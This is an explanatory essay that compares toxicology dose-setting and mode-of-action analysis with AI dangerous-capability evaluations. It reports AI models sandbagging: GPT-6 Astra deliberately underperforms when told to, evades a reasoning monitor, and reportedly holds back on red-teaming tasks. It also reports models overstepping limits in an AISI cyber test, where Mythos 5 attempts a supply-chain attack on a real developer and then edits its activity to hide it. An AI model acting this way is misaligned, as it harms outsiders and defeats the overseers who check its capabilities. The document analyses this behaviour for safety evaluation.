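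For AI, the majority's plan is the more practical of the two. In toxicology, a second test at a milder setting takes another two years and several hundred animals, but for a language model it often takes only a few days of computing. Evaluators can test the same model with all safeguards off and then switch them back on one at a time, so they have less reason than toxicologists to choose a single severity in advance.

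### Capping the dose where the body's response changes

The dispute is now about a more specific proposal. At low doses, the amount of a chemical in an animal's blood usually rises in proportion to the dose. At some point the gut can't absorb any more, or the enzymes that break the chemical down can't work any faster. *Principles of dose-setting in toxicology studies* recommends testing only up to this point, which it calls the kinetically determined maximum dose. Above it, the animal's body handles the chemical differently from the body of a person who takes in a little, so any harm may be irrelevant to that person. *A novel approach to calculating the kinetically derived maximum dose* proposes abandoning the maximum tolerated dose in regulatory studies altogether.

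Some laboratories already use such measurements. *Recommendations on dose level selection for repeat dose toxicity studies* describes a 90-day study of florpyrauxifen-benzyl in which rats showed no ill effects even at 1,000 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day. Blood tests showed that absorption levelled off above 100 milligrams. For the two-year study, the researchers set the top dose at 300 milligrams. They used the blood tests to avoid a pointlessly high dose but didn't treat the level where absorption changed as a strict cap.

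European regulators have resisted the cap. The European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific support for preparing an EU position in the 55th Session* reports that the EU's chemicals agency considers the cap unsuitable for classifying hazards. The agency wants laboratories to keep the maximum tolerated dose and report the blood measurements alongside it. An international expert group on pesticide residues was preparing guidance and aimed to finish it by September 2024.

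The two sides disagree partly because they have different purposes. Supporters of the cap want studies that identify safe exposures. The EU agency has to decide what a substance is capable of doing, because EU law attaches consequences to that classification regardless of exposure. AI developers make both kinds of judgment. Deciding whether a model has reached a capability level is a form of hazard classification, so the agency's reasoning favours a severe test. The chance that a member of the public gets harmful help also depends on exposure, so a severe test alone can't determine it.

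### Severity settings for AI models

An AI evaluator can choose among several test settings, each resembling a different deployment. Testing with the classifiers off shows what someone could get after bypassing them. Testing a helpful-only model comes closer to what a thief could get by stealing the weights and training away the refusals. Training the model further on the task is more severe still, and is realistic mainly for people who have the weights or can pay the developer to customise the model.

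Removing refusals doesn't always raise the score. OpenAI's helpful-only version of GPT-6 Astra did worse than the ordinary model on one protein task and slightly better on two other biology tests. In one of those tests, models predicted how well bat coronaviruses would enter the cells of various mammals. The helpful-only version scored 0.45 and the ordinary model 0.42, both below the warning level of 0.75. These differences are small enough that chance could explain them. OpenAI reported the better of the two scores on the protein task, which is a sensible precaution when it's unclear which version shows more of the model's ability.

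Repeated attempts can raise a score much more. If a model succeeds in 20% of independent attempts, at least one of five will succeed 67% of the time. At a 2% success rate, 100 attempts will include a success 87% of the time. OpenAI used this kind of scoring on ExploitBench, a test with 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. GPT-6 Astra had five attempts at each flaw, and one complete exploit earned full marks. It scored 100%, although OpenAI thinks the model's memory of old flaws may have inflated the result.

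This scoring is appropriate when an attacker can tell which attempt worked. A hacker can run five exploits and keep the one that works. Someone with five different laboratory protocols might need months to try them all and might misread the results, so the success rate of a single attempt is probably the better guide in that case. The calculation also assumes that attempts are independent, but a model that lacks some piece of knowledge may fail in the same way every time.

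The software around a model, which evaluators call a harness or scaffold, can matter as much as the model itself. It passes information to the model, carries out its actions and often helps it keep track of earlier steps. According to noze's company blog post *GPT-6 Astra*, ARC Prize, an organisation that tests how models cope with unfamiliar environments, gave GPT-6 Astra 63% on its ARC-AGI-3 test with one harness and 99% with another.

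The National Research Council's advice on doses therefore applies here. An AI evaluator should report the prompts, tools, extra training, number of attempts and computing budget, and explain why they were enough. Otherwise a reader can't tell whether a low score reflects the model's limits or a weak test.

### Counting refusals as successes

If no helpful-only version is available, evaluators have to decide how to score questions that the model won't answer. On OpenAI's hands-on biology test, GPT-6 Astra answered 38 of the 60 questions correctly and 6 incorrectly, and refused or evaded the other 16. It scores 63.33% if those 16 count as failures and 90.00% if they count as successes. To reach the warning level of 80%, it would have needed to answer at least 10 of them correctly.

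Each of those 16 questions had four options, so random guessing would get about four right and bring the score to 70%. If Astra knew the refused answers as often as it knew the others (38 out of 44), it would score 86% and pass the warning level. SecureBio makes a similar correction in its own tests by leaving refused questions out of the count. But the assumption that Astra knew both sets equally well could easily be wrong, since a model trained to refuse dangerous questions will not refuse a random sample, and the dangerous ones may be harder or easier than the rest.

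The adjustment affected OpenAI's other biology tests less. The table shows the four tests OpenAI used to judge whether Astra could give novices meaningful help with known biological threats. The last column is calculated from the published scores, assuming that refused questions originally earned no marks.

| Test | Warning level | Refusals as failures | Refusals as successes | Refusals left out |
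|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, with images | 31% | 55.78% | 63.11% | 60% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.36% | 45.37% | 43% |
| Hands-on knowledge | 80% | 63.33% | 90.00% | 86% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.44% | 63.46% | 57% |

Astra scores above the warning level on two of the four tests without the adjustment and on three with it. OpenAI reported three and treated the model as High in biology as a precaution. It also said that two of those three, the hands-on test and the test with unpublished protocols, may have become saturated (too easy to distinguish between strong models) and that it might retire them. Without them, Astra is above the level on one test and below it on the other. The High rating therefore depends less on how many scores are above the warning level than on OpenAI's decision to be cautious, which seems reasonable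 because rating the model too low could give novices access to dangerous help.

The adjusted scores are a poor guide to progress, however. A model that refused every question would score 100%, so better refusal training makes a model look more capable. Astra refused more often than earlier models on some of these tests, and OpenAI attributed most of the large jumps in its scores to the increase in refusals. A commentary on the system card, *GPT-6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, also called the few large jumps likely artifacts of the adjustment, and its author ended up with a lower opinion of Astra's biological ability. The adjustment is most useful as an upper bound when judging whether a model could be dangerous. For comparing models, a helpful-only version of each would be much better, because OpenAI could then score the answers instead of guessing at them.

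### Why a severe test can still give too low a score

In toxicology, a negative result from an animal test supports the conclusion that a substance is not a carcinogen only if the animals received close to the maximum tolerated dose. Similarly, a low score on a guardrails-off test is evidence that a model lacks an ability only if the evaluators tried hard enough to bring it out. Evaluators call a failure to do this under-elicitation.

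A test can underestimate a model's dangerous capabilities for many ordinary reasons. The evaluators may run out of time or money before they find the right prompts and tools. Criminals and state agencies can keep looking for months after the release, and they can use methods invented after the test. Removing refusals may leave some evasive answers behind or slightly damage the model's other abilities. A fault in the test can also produce a low score. On a protein-binding test that OpenAI is retiring, both Astra and its helpful-only version scored 0.0%, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.6%. When a generally stronger model does worse than its predecessor, evaluators should check the test for faults before concluding that the model has lost the ability.

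A model that recognised a dangerous-capability test might also underperform deliberately, perhaps because it expected a high score to lead to restrictions or further training. Researchers call this sandbagging. Toxicology has no equivalent, because a rat can't choose how its body responds to a dose. If a model sandbagged, its developer would choose safeguards suited to a less capable model.

OpenAI tested whether Astra could sandbag, or deliberately underperform, by telling it to. On 400 multiple-choice questions about dangerous subjects, the instruction cut accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. A separate monitor read the model's written reasoning for signs of sandbagging. When OpenAI also told Astra to avoid detection, the monitor caught fewer than 11% of the questions it deliberately got wrong. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the monitor had caught nearly all of them. OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't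 reliably catch a model that tried to sandbag in secret.

Those results show that Astra can hide its ability when told to, but not how often it would do so otherwise. When OpenAI told Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning but didn't tell it to evade the monitor, Astra did not try to disguise what it was doing. But *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Astra underperformed on safety research tasks, including red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed it. A model that holds back on exploit-writing during research could also hold back on a cyber capability test, which would make its score too low.

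Evaluators can reduce the risk that a model fails on purpose by comparing its results across related tasks and investigating any that are surprisingly poor. They can also train the model to succeed at the task, which makes it harder for the model to keep failing deliberately. This training works best when evaluators can check the answer, as they can with an exploit. It is much harder for a new biological design, because evaluators may have to make the design to find out whether it works. Neither method can prove that a model has shown everything it can do.

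The European Commission published the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025 as a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to test their most advanced models with elicitation methods that are at least state of the art and that minimise the risks of both ordinary under-elicitation and sandbagging. The code's examples include more computing time, better tools and scaffolding, improved prompts and extra training. At a minimum, evaluators have to match the efforts of attackers relevant to the risk being tested and give the model the tools it is likely to have in normal use.

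This is closer to the majority's position in the toxicologists' dispute than to the minority's. The code uses realistic attackers to set a minimum for how hard evaluators must try, whereas the minority would have used realistic exposure to set a maximum dose. The code doesn't specify how many attempts or how much money would be enough, and a fixed number would soon be out of date. The requirement on sandbagging is the hardest to check, because a company could use the best methods available and still have no dependable way to know whether they had worked, as OpenAI found with Astra.

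## Checking whether the test conditions caused the result

A severe test can produce an effect that would never occur under ordinary conditions. Critics of the maximum tolerated dose say this about many rat tumours. Toxicologists have not settled that argument for chemicals in general, but they can sometimes settle it for a single chemical by working out how it caused the tumours. If the process needs something that only rats have, or starts only at enormous doses, the tumours give little reason to worry about people. AI evaluators have to make a similar judgment when a model does something alarming under unusual test conditions.

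### How toxicologists trace a tumour to its cause

A mode-of-action analysis starts with a list of key events. These are the measurable steps between the dose and the tumour, and the tumour depends on each of them. For a chemical that poisons cells, the key events might be cell death and then extra cell division.

Researchers next check whether each event is necessary. The event should occur at doses no higher than those that cause tumours, and before the tumours appear. The best evidence comes from preventing one event while keeping the dose the same. If the animals still get tumours, either that event was not necessary or the chemical has a second way of causing them, so researchers also look for other explanations, such as direct damage to DNA.

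They then ask whether humans lack something that the process needs and, if not, whether the process could start at the doses people receive. The US Environmental Protection Agency's 2005 cancer guidelines and a 2006 framework from a World Health Organization programme both follow roughly this order. The default assumption is that the tumours are relevant to humans unless the evidence clearly shows otherwise.

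### Saccharin and the rat bladder

In the 1970s, male rats developed bladder tumours when sodium saccharin, an artificial sweetener, made up 5% or more of their diet. The US Food and Drug Administration proposed a ban in 1977, but Congress blocked it and required a warning label instead. In 1981 the National Toxicology Program, a US government body, added saccharin to its list of substances it reasonably expects to cause cancer in people.

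Saccharin does not damage DNA directly, and it passes through the body almost unchanged, so researchers looked at the urine. Male rats have concentrated, protein-rich urine, and very large doses of sodium saccharin make calcium phosphate form solid particles in it. The particles injure the lining of the bladder. Cells then divide to repair it, and over a lifetime the extra division leads to tumours.

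Researchers tested this explanation by making the rats' urine more acidic, which prevented the damage even though the rats still received saccharin. The acid form of saccharin had little effect, while huge doses of some other sodium salts, including a form of vitamin C, had effects similar to sodium saccharin's. The damage therefore required the particles but not saccharin itself.

Human urine contains much less protein than rat urine. To match the rats' dose, a person weighing 70 kilograms would have to eat roughly 140 grams of sodium saccharin a day. Monkeys that received saccharin for up to 23 years showed no bladder damage, and studies of people found no consistent link with bladder cancer. The National Toxicology Program removed saccharin from its list in 2000, although a panel of outside advisers had voted 4 to 3 against removal in 1997.

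### A protein in male rats' kidneys

In the second classic case, rats and people differ more in biology than in dose. Male rats make a protein called alpha-2u-globulin in their livers and pass large amounts of it through their kidneys. Some chemicals, including d-limonene from orange peel, attach to the protein and make it harder for kidney cells to break down. Droplets of protein build up, cells die, others divide to replace them, and some rats get kidney tumours.

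Female rats and mice of both sexes don't develop this damage. Male rats of a strain whose livers don't make the protein don't develop it either, which is strong evidence that the protein is necessary. Humans have no comparable protein in similar amounts. In 1991 the Environmental Protection Agency decided to disregard kidney tumours that arise in this way, but only if the droplets increase in the kidneys of dosed male rats, the protein in them is alpha-2u-globulin, and the other expected signs of damage are present. Tumours in other organs or in female rats still count against the chemical.

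Some toxicologists doubt that the protein explains as much as the agency assumed. National Toxicology Program scientists compared studies of several such chemicals and found that the severity of the protein damage was only weakly related to the number of tumours. If the damage were the whole cause, the relationship would probably be stronger.

### When a "rat only" argument fails

A correct explanation can still be incomplete. DEHP, a chemical that makes plastics flexible, causes liver tumours in rats and mice. It activates a receptor called PPAR-alpha, which leads liver cells to divide, and human livers respond much less strongly when this receptor is activated. In 2000 the International Agency for Research on Cancer therefore decided that the tumours were not relevant to people and moved DEHP from "possibly carcinogenic to humans" to "not classifiable".

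In 2007 Japanese researchers reported that mice lacking the receptor still developed liver tumours when given DEHP. In other experiments, mice whose liver receptor was permanently active had the extra cell division but no tumours. The receptor might still contribute, but it no longer seemed to be the only way DEHP could cause cancer. In 2011 the agency moved DEHP back to "possibly carcinogenic".

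A manufacturer has more reason to fund research that might explain away a tumour than research that might confirm the danger. An AI developer has a similar incentive to blame a bad result on the test. Either explanation could still be right, but the incentive is a reason to ask for experiments as well as a plausible explanation.

### The incident of July 2026

In the AI Security Institute (AISI) cyber test of July 2026, agents acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. The test suits this kind of analysis because the conditions were unusual and the behaviour was serious. According to AISI, the test covered seven models and compared two simulated networks, one old and one new. Each agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data.

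In the worst run, the one with the invented identities, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means hiding malicious code in software that other people will download and trust. Its target was a public project on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. When someone publicly challenged its proposed change, Mythos 5 edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The project's maintainer rejected the change. AISI has found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

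Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs were affected. GPT-5.6 Sol had one affected run out of 35, and the other five models had none in 44.

These counts are less informative than they look. Most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort. The runs were also not independent, because an agent left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. The absence of such actions by the other five models is also weak evidence, since each model had only about nine runs. A model that behaved this way in 10% of runs would have a 39% chance of not doing so in any of nine.

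Still, Mythos 5 accounted for most of the trouble but only about a third of the runs. The model made a difference, so the test conditions alone don't explain the behaviour.

### Testing the proposed causes

AISI had given the agents open internet access so that they could download tools. Without it, no agent could have reached a real person. But internet access wasn't necessary for the attempt, since models tried the same kind of attack on fictional people in later simulations that had no internet connection.

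The developers' cyber classifiers were off during the test, and AISI's incident doesn't show what would have happened with them on. Anthropic has investigated four similar incidents of its own, in which Claude models reached the real internet through a configuration mistake and broke into outside systems. It found that the classifiers on Fable 5, its public model, would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. Disabling classifiers probably lets an attack go much further, although it doesn't give a model a reason to start one. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that invited users get Mythos 5 without the classifiers built into Fable 5, so this test condition also applies to their real use of the model.

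A third proposed cause is that the task seemed impossible. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to conclude that it could succeed only by going outside the intended task. AISI thinks such tasks make models more likely to break rules. OpenAI used only very hard or impossible problems when it tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol would attack decoy systems, so that test can't separate the effect of difficulty from the model's general tendency to cheat.

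Some of the agents that misbehaved in AISI's test had the instructions they needed to solve the task properly. An apparently impossible task was therefore not necessary for the misbehaviour, just as a key event in toxicology is not necessary for tumours if they still appear when it is prevented. It may have made the misbehaviour more common, but with only 10 affected runs, comparing the solvable and unsolvable ones would give a very rough estimate of how much.

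The last proposed cause is the lack of explicit limits. Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* notes that AISI had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. AISI had thought such instructions might be unnecessary for models with alignment training. This cause has the best experimental evidence because AISI later added the missing limits in simulations.

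The agents were also assigned to hack something, a condition that AISI's list leaves implicit. This is why Anthropic considers the behaviour in its own incidents unlikely in ordinary use. The table gives a rough judgment of where each condition would occur outside a test.

| Condition | Public users of a filtered model | Vetted users with fewer filters | Agents inside the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
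| Internet access | Often, when the model works as an agent | Usually | Often, unless a sandbox prevents it |
| No cyber classifiers | Only if someone gets past them | Yes, for Mythos 5 | Depends on the developer |
| Task that seems impossible | Sometimes, by accident | Sometimes, by accident | Sometimes, by accident |
| No explicit limits | Usually | Less often, because professional security tests normally have a written scope | Varies |
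| Assignment to attack a system | Rarely | Often | In security research and testing |

Vetted security work can involve all of the test conditions at once, but a typical public user's request would involve far fewer.

### Replaying the attack with different information

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) describes the institute's attempt to find the cause by experiment. The researchers went back to the point just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code. On long tasks, a model's software periodically replaces the full record of its work with a summary, and the researchers could edit this summary to change what the model knew. They then let Mythos 5 continue for up to 50 turns while another program simulated the outside world's responses.

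The original summary used words such as "persona" and "sim" for real people and systems. The researchers replaced these with neutral words, and Mythos 5 still attacked. They then added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test and that the internet was real. With all 16 included, Mythos 5 continued its attack, or prepared to, in all 25 runs.

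In separate runs, the researchers asked Mythos 5 directly about the situation. After about four additions, it usually said that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test. So it could draw the right conclusion when asked, but didn't act on it while working.

An explicit prohibition had a much larger effect. When the researchers kept the 16 additions and inserted a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", Mythos 5 continued in 3 of 25 runs (12%). With so few runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. The researchers acknowledge that the rate might be lower if the prohibition came directly from the user instead of a summary. Even so, the contrast suggests that the attack depended more on the lack of a clear prohibition than on a lack of information about the victim.

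Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also often attacked in situations where, when asked, they said an attack would cause real harm. This finding depends partly on what the models were asked. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between what the models said and what they did was clear in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but slight or absent in the others. A seventh model, Opus 5.5, did not attack.

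### Simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra and other models

To test whether the problem went beyond one transcript, the institute generated 100 fictional scenarios. In each, a model faced a cyber challenge with a stated target and began with a summary of its earlier failed attempts. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the stated scope, and how often it stated in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated.

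| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Stated that results were fabricated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Under 10% |

The rate for Opus 4.8 may be too low because the model ran out of space for its record in 153 of 200 runs. All the rates are for agents that have already failed several times, as the July agent had, but most agents in use have not.

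The institute also reported a lower rate for GPT-6 Astra. In one set of simulations, 60 of 499 runs (12%) included supply-chain attacks. When the instructions excluded internet use more explicitly, 2 of 500 runs (0.4%) did.

With this many runs, chance can't explain the difference between 12% and 32%, so the conditions or the counting method must have differed. The 32% rate comes from runs at the model's maximum reasoning effort and includes any attempt to deliver malicious code. A different version of the model, different wording of the scope or a narrower definition of an attack could produce a lower rate. An assessor shouldn't average the two rates or treat either as the rate at which Astra attacks outsiders in normal use.

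The fall from 12% to 0.4% is more informative than any single rate. Toxicologists compare dosed animals with controls from the same study because tumour rates vary between laboratories. Similarly, comparing two sets of runs that differ mainly in their instructions can show what the instructions did, even if the scenarios exaggerate the overall rate. The clearer instructions apparently prevented nearly all the attacks. The remaining rate could still be as high as 1.3% (the upper bound at 95% confidence), and an agent's user would have to know which restrictions to state.

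UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that Astra conducts these attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models, which is consistent with the table. OpenAI's decoy test gave the opposite order. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the decoys more than half the time, while Astra never did. OpenAI cautions that its test covered only two planted systems. A model can evidently avoid one kind of forbidden target and still attack another, so a zero on one test doesn't rule out attacks elsewhere.

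### If the model thought nothing was real

Mythos 5 often described the people it attacked as part of the exercise. If it sincerely believed this, simulated tests could overstate the risk, because a model might do things to fictional people that it would not do to real ones.

A model that suspects its good behaviour is being tested can behave better than usual, which biases the result in the other direction. In only 2% of its simulated runs did Mythos 5 raise the possibility of a test, but newer Anthropic models raised it much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't tell how much of those models' low attack rates is due to better alignment and how much to evaluation awareness. The main worry for GPT-6 Astra is instead that its 32% may be too high as a guide to real situations, because it usually said that its results were fabricated.

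In July 2026, Anthropic called its own incidents closer to operational failures because Claude appeared, from what it said, to think that its real targets were simulated. After further experiments, Anthropic withdrew that explanation and wrote that it shouldn't have made strong claims about what Claude believed based on what Claude said it believed. In one experiment, it showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from an incident without the rest of the task. The copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than Mythos 5 had been during the incident.

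The institute's researchers found a similar bias when they asked Mythos 5 whether the maintainer was real. In 90% of its answers, the model cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was fictional, although many human programmers keep such files. In 17%, it argued that a real exercise would never authorise an attack on an outsider, so this person must be part of the exercise. That reasoning holds only if somebody had authorised the attack. The researchers listed 15 kinds of bad argument, and all of them supported the conclusion that let the model continue.

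The researchers call this motivated reasoning. If they are right, the model believed the maintainer was fictional partly because it was pursuing its task, so the belief doesn't independently excuse its behavior. The evidence for this is indirect, since it comes mostly from the model's own statements and the researchers had no access to details of its training. Anthropic's experiments also suggest that Mythos 5 still responded to evidence to some extent, since it stopped once it had unambiguous proof that it was on the real internet.

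Even a sincere mistake about being in a simulation would matter for deployment if models also make it there. Järviniemi and colleagues cite an OpenAI finding that models showed signs of thinking they were in a simulation in 0.76% of internal traffic. The mistake therefore does occur outside tests, though this doesn't mean that the models attacked anyone. The mistake can also weaken monitoring. Anthropic found that one kind of monitor would have missed its Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the situation as unreal.

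### Did the test create the behaviour or reveal it?

One reason to blame the test conditions is that several had to occur together. The agents were assigned to hack, with an open connection, no cyber classifiers and no stated limits on using the internet. Even then, 112 of the 122 runs had no unsanctioned action. Clearer instructions nearly eliminated the behaviour in Astra's simulations. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts, mostly from tests and training, and found no case as severe as the four incidents it had already identified. The institute's simulated scenarios also can't show how common the behaviour is in deployment, because researchers designed them to elicit it. UK AISI's *How do environmental factors impact AI behaviour?* acknowledges this criticism of tests that deliberately search for bad behaviour.

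On the other hand, nobody told Mythos 5 to deceive or attack outsiders, and it did so even in some runs where it could have solved the task properly. It continued when researchers added evidence that the victim was real, and models from two companies behaved similarly. Before July, UK AISI had counted how often models went outside the scope of its cyber tasks or broke explicit rules, and had found unprompted cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

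The models' stated reasons for stopping are also worrying. Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra mostly said that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, while Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles, such as being unable to create an account. GPT-5.5's rate of 0% may therefore reflect a lack of ability or opportunity more than restraint, and a more capable model with the same inclinations could have a higher rate.

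The evidence for Mythos 5 better supports the second reading. To dismiss the incident as toxicologists dismissed saccharin's bladder tumours, an assessor would need to show that some necessary condition can't occur in deployment, and none of the proposed causes meets that standard. The case is more like DEHP, where the first explanation covered only part of the evidence. But the test conditions clearly affected how often the behaviour occurred, so an assessor can't use the 21% rate from the original Mythos 5 runs or the 60% rate from the simulations as a deployment rate. Nearly all the evidence also comes from hacking exercises. Assessing an agent that books travel or edits spreadsheets would require similar experiments on those tasks, changing the internet connection, the classifiers and the stated limits one at a time.

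## Estimating the effect when guardrails are partly or fully in place

A dangerous result can be genuine and still come from extreme conditions. Mythos 5 attacked outsiders when its cyber classifiers were off, and rats in a cancer study eat far more of a chemical than people do. The assessor has to estimate how much of the effect remains in ordinary conditions. Toxicologists do this by extending a curve from the tested doses down to low ones, although they can rarely check its shape. AI evaluators have a more basic problem, because it isn't clear that removing safeguards produces a curve.

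### Where the curve starts

For decades toxicologists started from the highest dose that had no significant effect in a study. That dose depends on which doses the laboratory chose to test. It also tends to be higher in small studies, which miss more effects and so can make a chemical look safer than a larger study would.

In 1984 the statistician Kenny Crump proposed a replacement, the benchmark dose, in *A New Method for Determining Allowable Daily Intakes*. An analyst fits a curve to the results from every dose group, finds the dose that raises the risk by a chosen amount, often 10%, and uses the lower 95% confidence limit on that dose as the starting point. A smaller study has a wider confidence interval, so it now gives a lower, more cautious starting point.

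The rise in risk usually means extra risk. If P(0) is the tumour rate in undosed animals and P(d) is the rate at dose d, the extra risk is (P(d) − P(0)) / (1 − P(0)). This is the proportion of animals that get a tumour at that dose, among those that would not have had one otherwise. If 10% of undosed animals have tumours, an extra risk of 10% means a total rate of 19%.

For carcinogens, regulators generally use the lower limit on the dose that causes tumours in 10% of animals as the point of departure (Gold, 2003). They draw a straight line from that point to zero unless the evidence supports a curve that bends below it. If the evidence does support such a curve, they divide the point of departure by the dose people are likely to receive to get the margin of exposure, and someone then has to decide whether that margin is large enough.

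The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set out a similar procedure in its *Guidelines for Carcinogen Risk Assessment* (2005). According to an EPA summary, assessors analyse the observed data with the same kind of model however the chemical causes cancer, and the method may change only below the point of departure. There, they use the straight line for chemicals that damage DNA directly, and by default when nobody has established the mode of action. A detailed biological model of how the tumours form would be better than either method, but few chemicals have enough data for one.

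### Three curves through one result

Suppose a chemical causes tumours in 10% of animals at a dose of 100 units, no undosed animal has a tumour, and people receive a dose of 1. The table shows the risk if it rises in proportion to the dose, with the square of the dose, or in a straight line from a threshold at dose 10.

| Curve | Dose 100 | Dose 50 | Dose 10 | Dose 1 | Cases per million people at dose 1 |
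|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 10% | 5% | 1% | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| Quadratic | 10% | 2.5% | 0.1% | 0.001% | 10 |
| Threshold at 10 | 10% | 4.4% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

All three curves fit the result at dose 100 perfectly, so it gives no basis for choosing between them. Testing a second group of 50 animals at dose 50 helps little, because the curves predict averages of 2.5, 1.25 and 2.2 tumours, and chance could easily hide such small differences. Telling the linear curve from the quadratic one at that dose would take several hundred animals. At dose 1, a laboratory could rule out the linear estimate only if about 3,000 animals all stayed free of tumours.

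Using more animals at the top dose would reduce sampling error, which is a much smaller source of uncertainty than the shape of the curve. If 5 of 50 animals develop tumours, the true rate could be as high as 20% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Using that limit instead of the observed 10% would double the linear estimate at dose 1, from 0.1% to 0.2%. Switching from the linear curve to the quadratic one would divide the estimate by 100.

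### Five million-fold disagreement over saccharin

The statistician Nathan Mantel and the cancer researcher Ray Bryan addressed this problem in *"Safety" Testing of Carcinogenic Agents* (1961). They argued that nobody can determine a safe dose without first deciding how small a risk is permissible. They extrapolated with a bell-shaped distribution and a deliberately shallow slope. In the example above, their curve gives a risk of about 0.05% at dose 1, half the linear estimate. At dose 0.01, it gives about one in 16 million, while the straight line gives one in 100,000. Two curves that differ only by a factor of two at one low dose can therefore be far apart at a lower one.

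In 1978 a National Academy of Sciences committee used rat data on saccharin to estimate how many bladder cancers would occur over a lifetime among a million people who each consumed 120 milligrams of it a day. The committee applied several curves to the data and tried three ways of converting a rat's dose into a human one.

| Curve | Dose per kilogram per day | Dose by body surface area | Total lifetime dose per kilogram |
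|---|---|---|---|
| Single-hit (one event can start a cancer) | 210 | 1,200 | 5,200 |
| Mantel and Bryan's curve | 21 | 450 | 4,200 |
| Multistage, with a squared term | – | 5 | – |
| Multi-hit (several events are necessary) | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

The highest estimate is about five million times the lowest, mostly because of the choice of curve. Switching curves changes the estimate more than a million-fold when the conversion from rats to people is by surface area, while switching the conversion method changes it 25-fold with the single-hit curve.

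The rat experiments were fairly consistent. The Office of Technology Assessment (1977), which advised the US Congress, noted that every experiment covering two generations of rats had been positive, and found no negative experiment of comparable design. The committee could still reach a rough judgment. A wire report from the time, NZPA-Reuter's *Saccharin ‘cancer risk’*, quotes it as calling saccharin a "low-potency carcinogen" compared with others. But regulators couldn't tell from such a vague judgment whether to expect thousands of cancers or none.

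Critics thought the straight line was clearly wrong for saccharin. *Sweet Truth* (1984), an article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, argued that the data implied risk rises with the cube of the dose, so a hundredfold fall in dose would cut risk a million-fold. The US Food and Drug Administration had assumed a straight line and put the risk at no more than a few thousand bladder cancers a year, so lowering that estimate by even a few orders of magnitude would leave almost no cases.

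Later work on rats' urine supported the critics' conclusion. According to California's environmental health agency, OEHHA, it led the International Agency for Research on Cancer to reclassify the sweetener in 1999. Fitting better curves to the tumour counts could not have produced that evidence.

### The argument for a straight line

The linear no-threshold assumption is partly precautionary, but there is also a theoretical argument for it. People get cancer without exposure to the chemical being studied, so some cancer-causing process is already active in their bodies. *Fundamental carcinogenic processes and their implications for low dose risk assessment* (Crump, Hoel and colleagues, 1976) showed that if a chemical adds to such a process, the extra risk at low doses will be proportional to the dose under almost any model.

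This happens because nearly any smooth curve looks straight over a short enough stretch. Suppose risk rises with the square of the total dose, and the body's own processes already contribute 10 units. The extra risk from an outside dose d is then proportional to (10 + d)² − 10², or 20d + d². When d is small, 20d is much larger than d², so the extra risk is nearly proportional to d. If the chemical still causes 10% extra risk at dose 100, the extra risk at dose 1 is about 0.018%, roughly 18 times the estimate from the quadratic curve without a background.

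It is also less than a fifth of the 0.1% that the straight line gives. Crump and his co-authors' argument supports a straight line near zero, but that line can be much less steep than one drawn down from the point of departure. The argument also applies only if the chemical adds to a process that is already under way, and not if it works by a separate one, as saccharin does when it forms particles in a rat's bladder.

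A population is also unlikely to have a sharp threshold because people differ. Each person may tolerate a small dose, but age, illness, genes and other exposures make some people less tolerant. As the dose rises, it passes one person's limit after another, so the risk for the whole population rises gradually, though not necessarily in a straight line.

### Thresholds and hormesis

People who favour thresholds point to the body's defences. Cells repair damaged DNA, and badly damaged cells often die before they can become cancerous. If these defences can deal with all the extra damage from a low dose, the dose adds no risk. Supporters of the linear assumption reply that repair sometimes fails, and that a little more damage means a few more failures.

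The toxicologist Edward Calabrese goes further, arguing that low doses of many harmful agents are beneficial, a pattern called hormesis. For example, a mild stress might trigger more repair than is needed to fix the damage it causes. In 2003, he and Linda Baldwin reported that hormesis was about two and a half times as common as a simple threshold in the published experiments that met their criteria.

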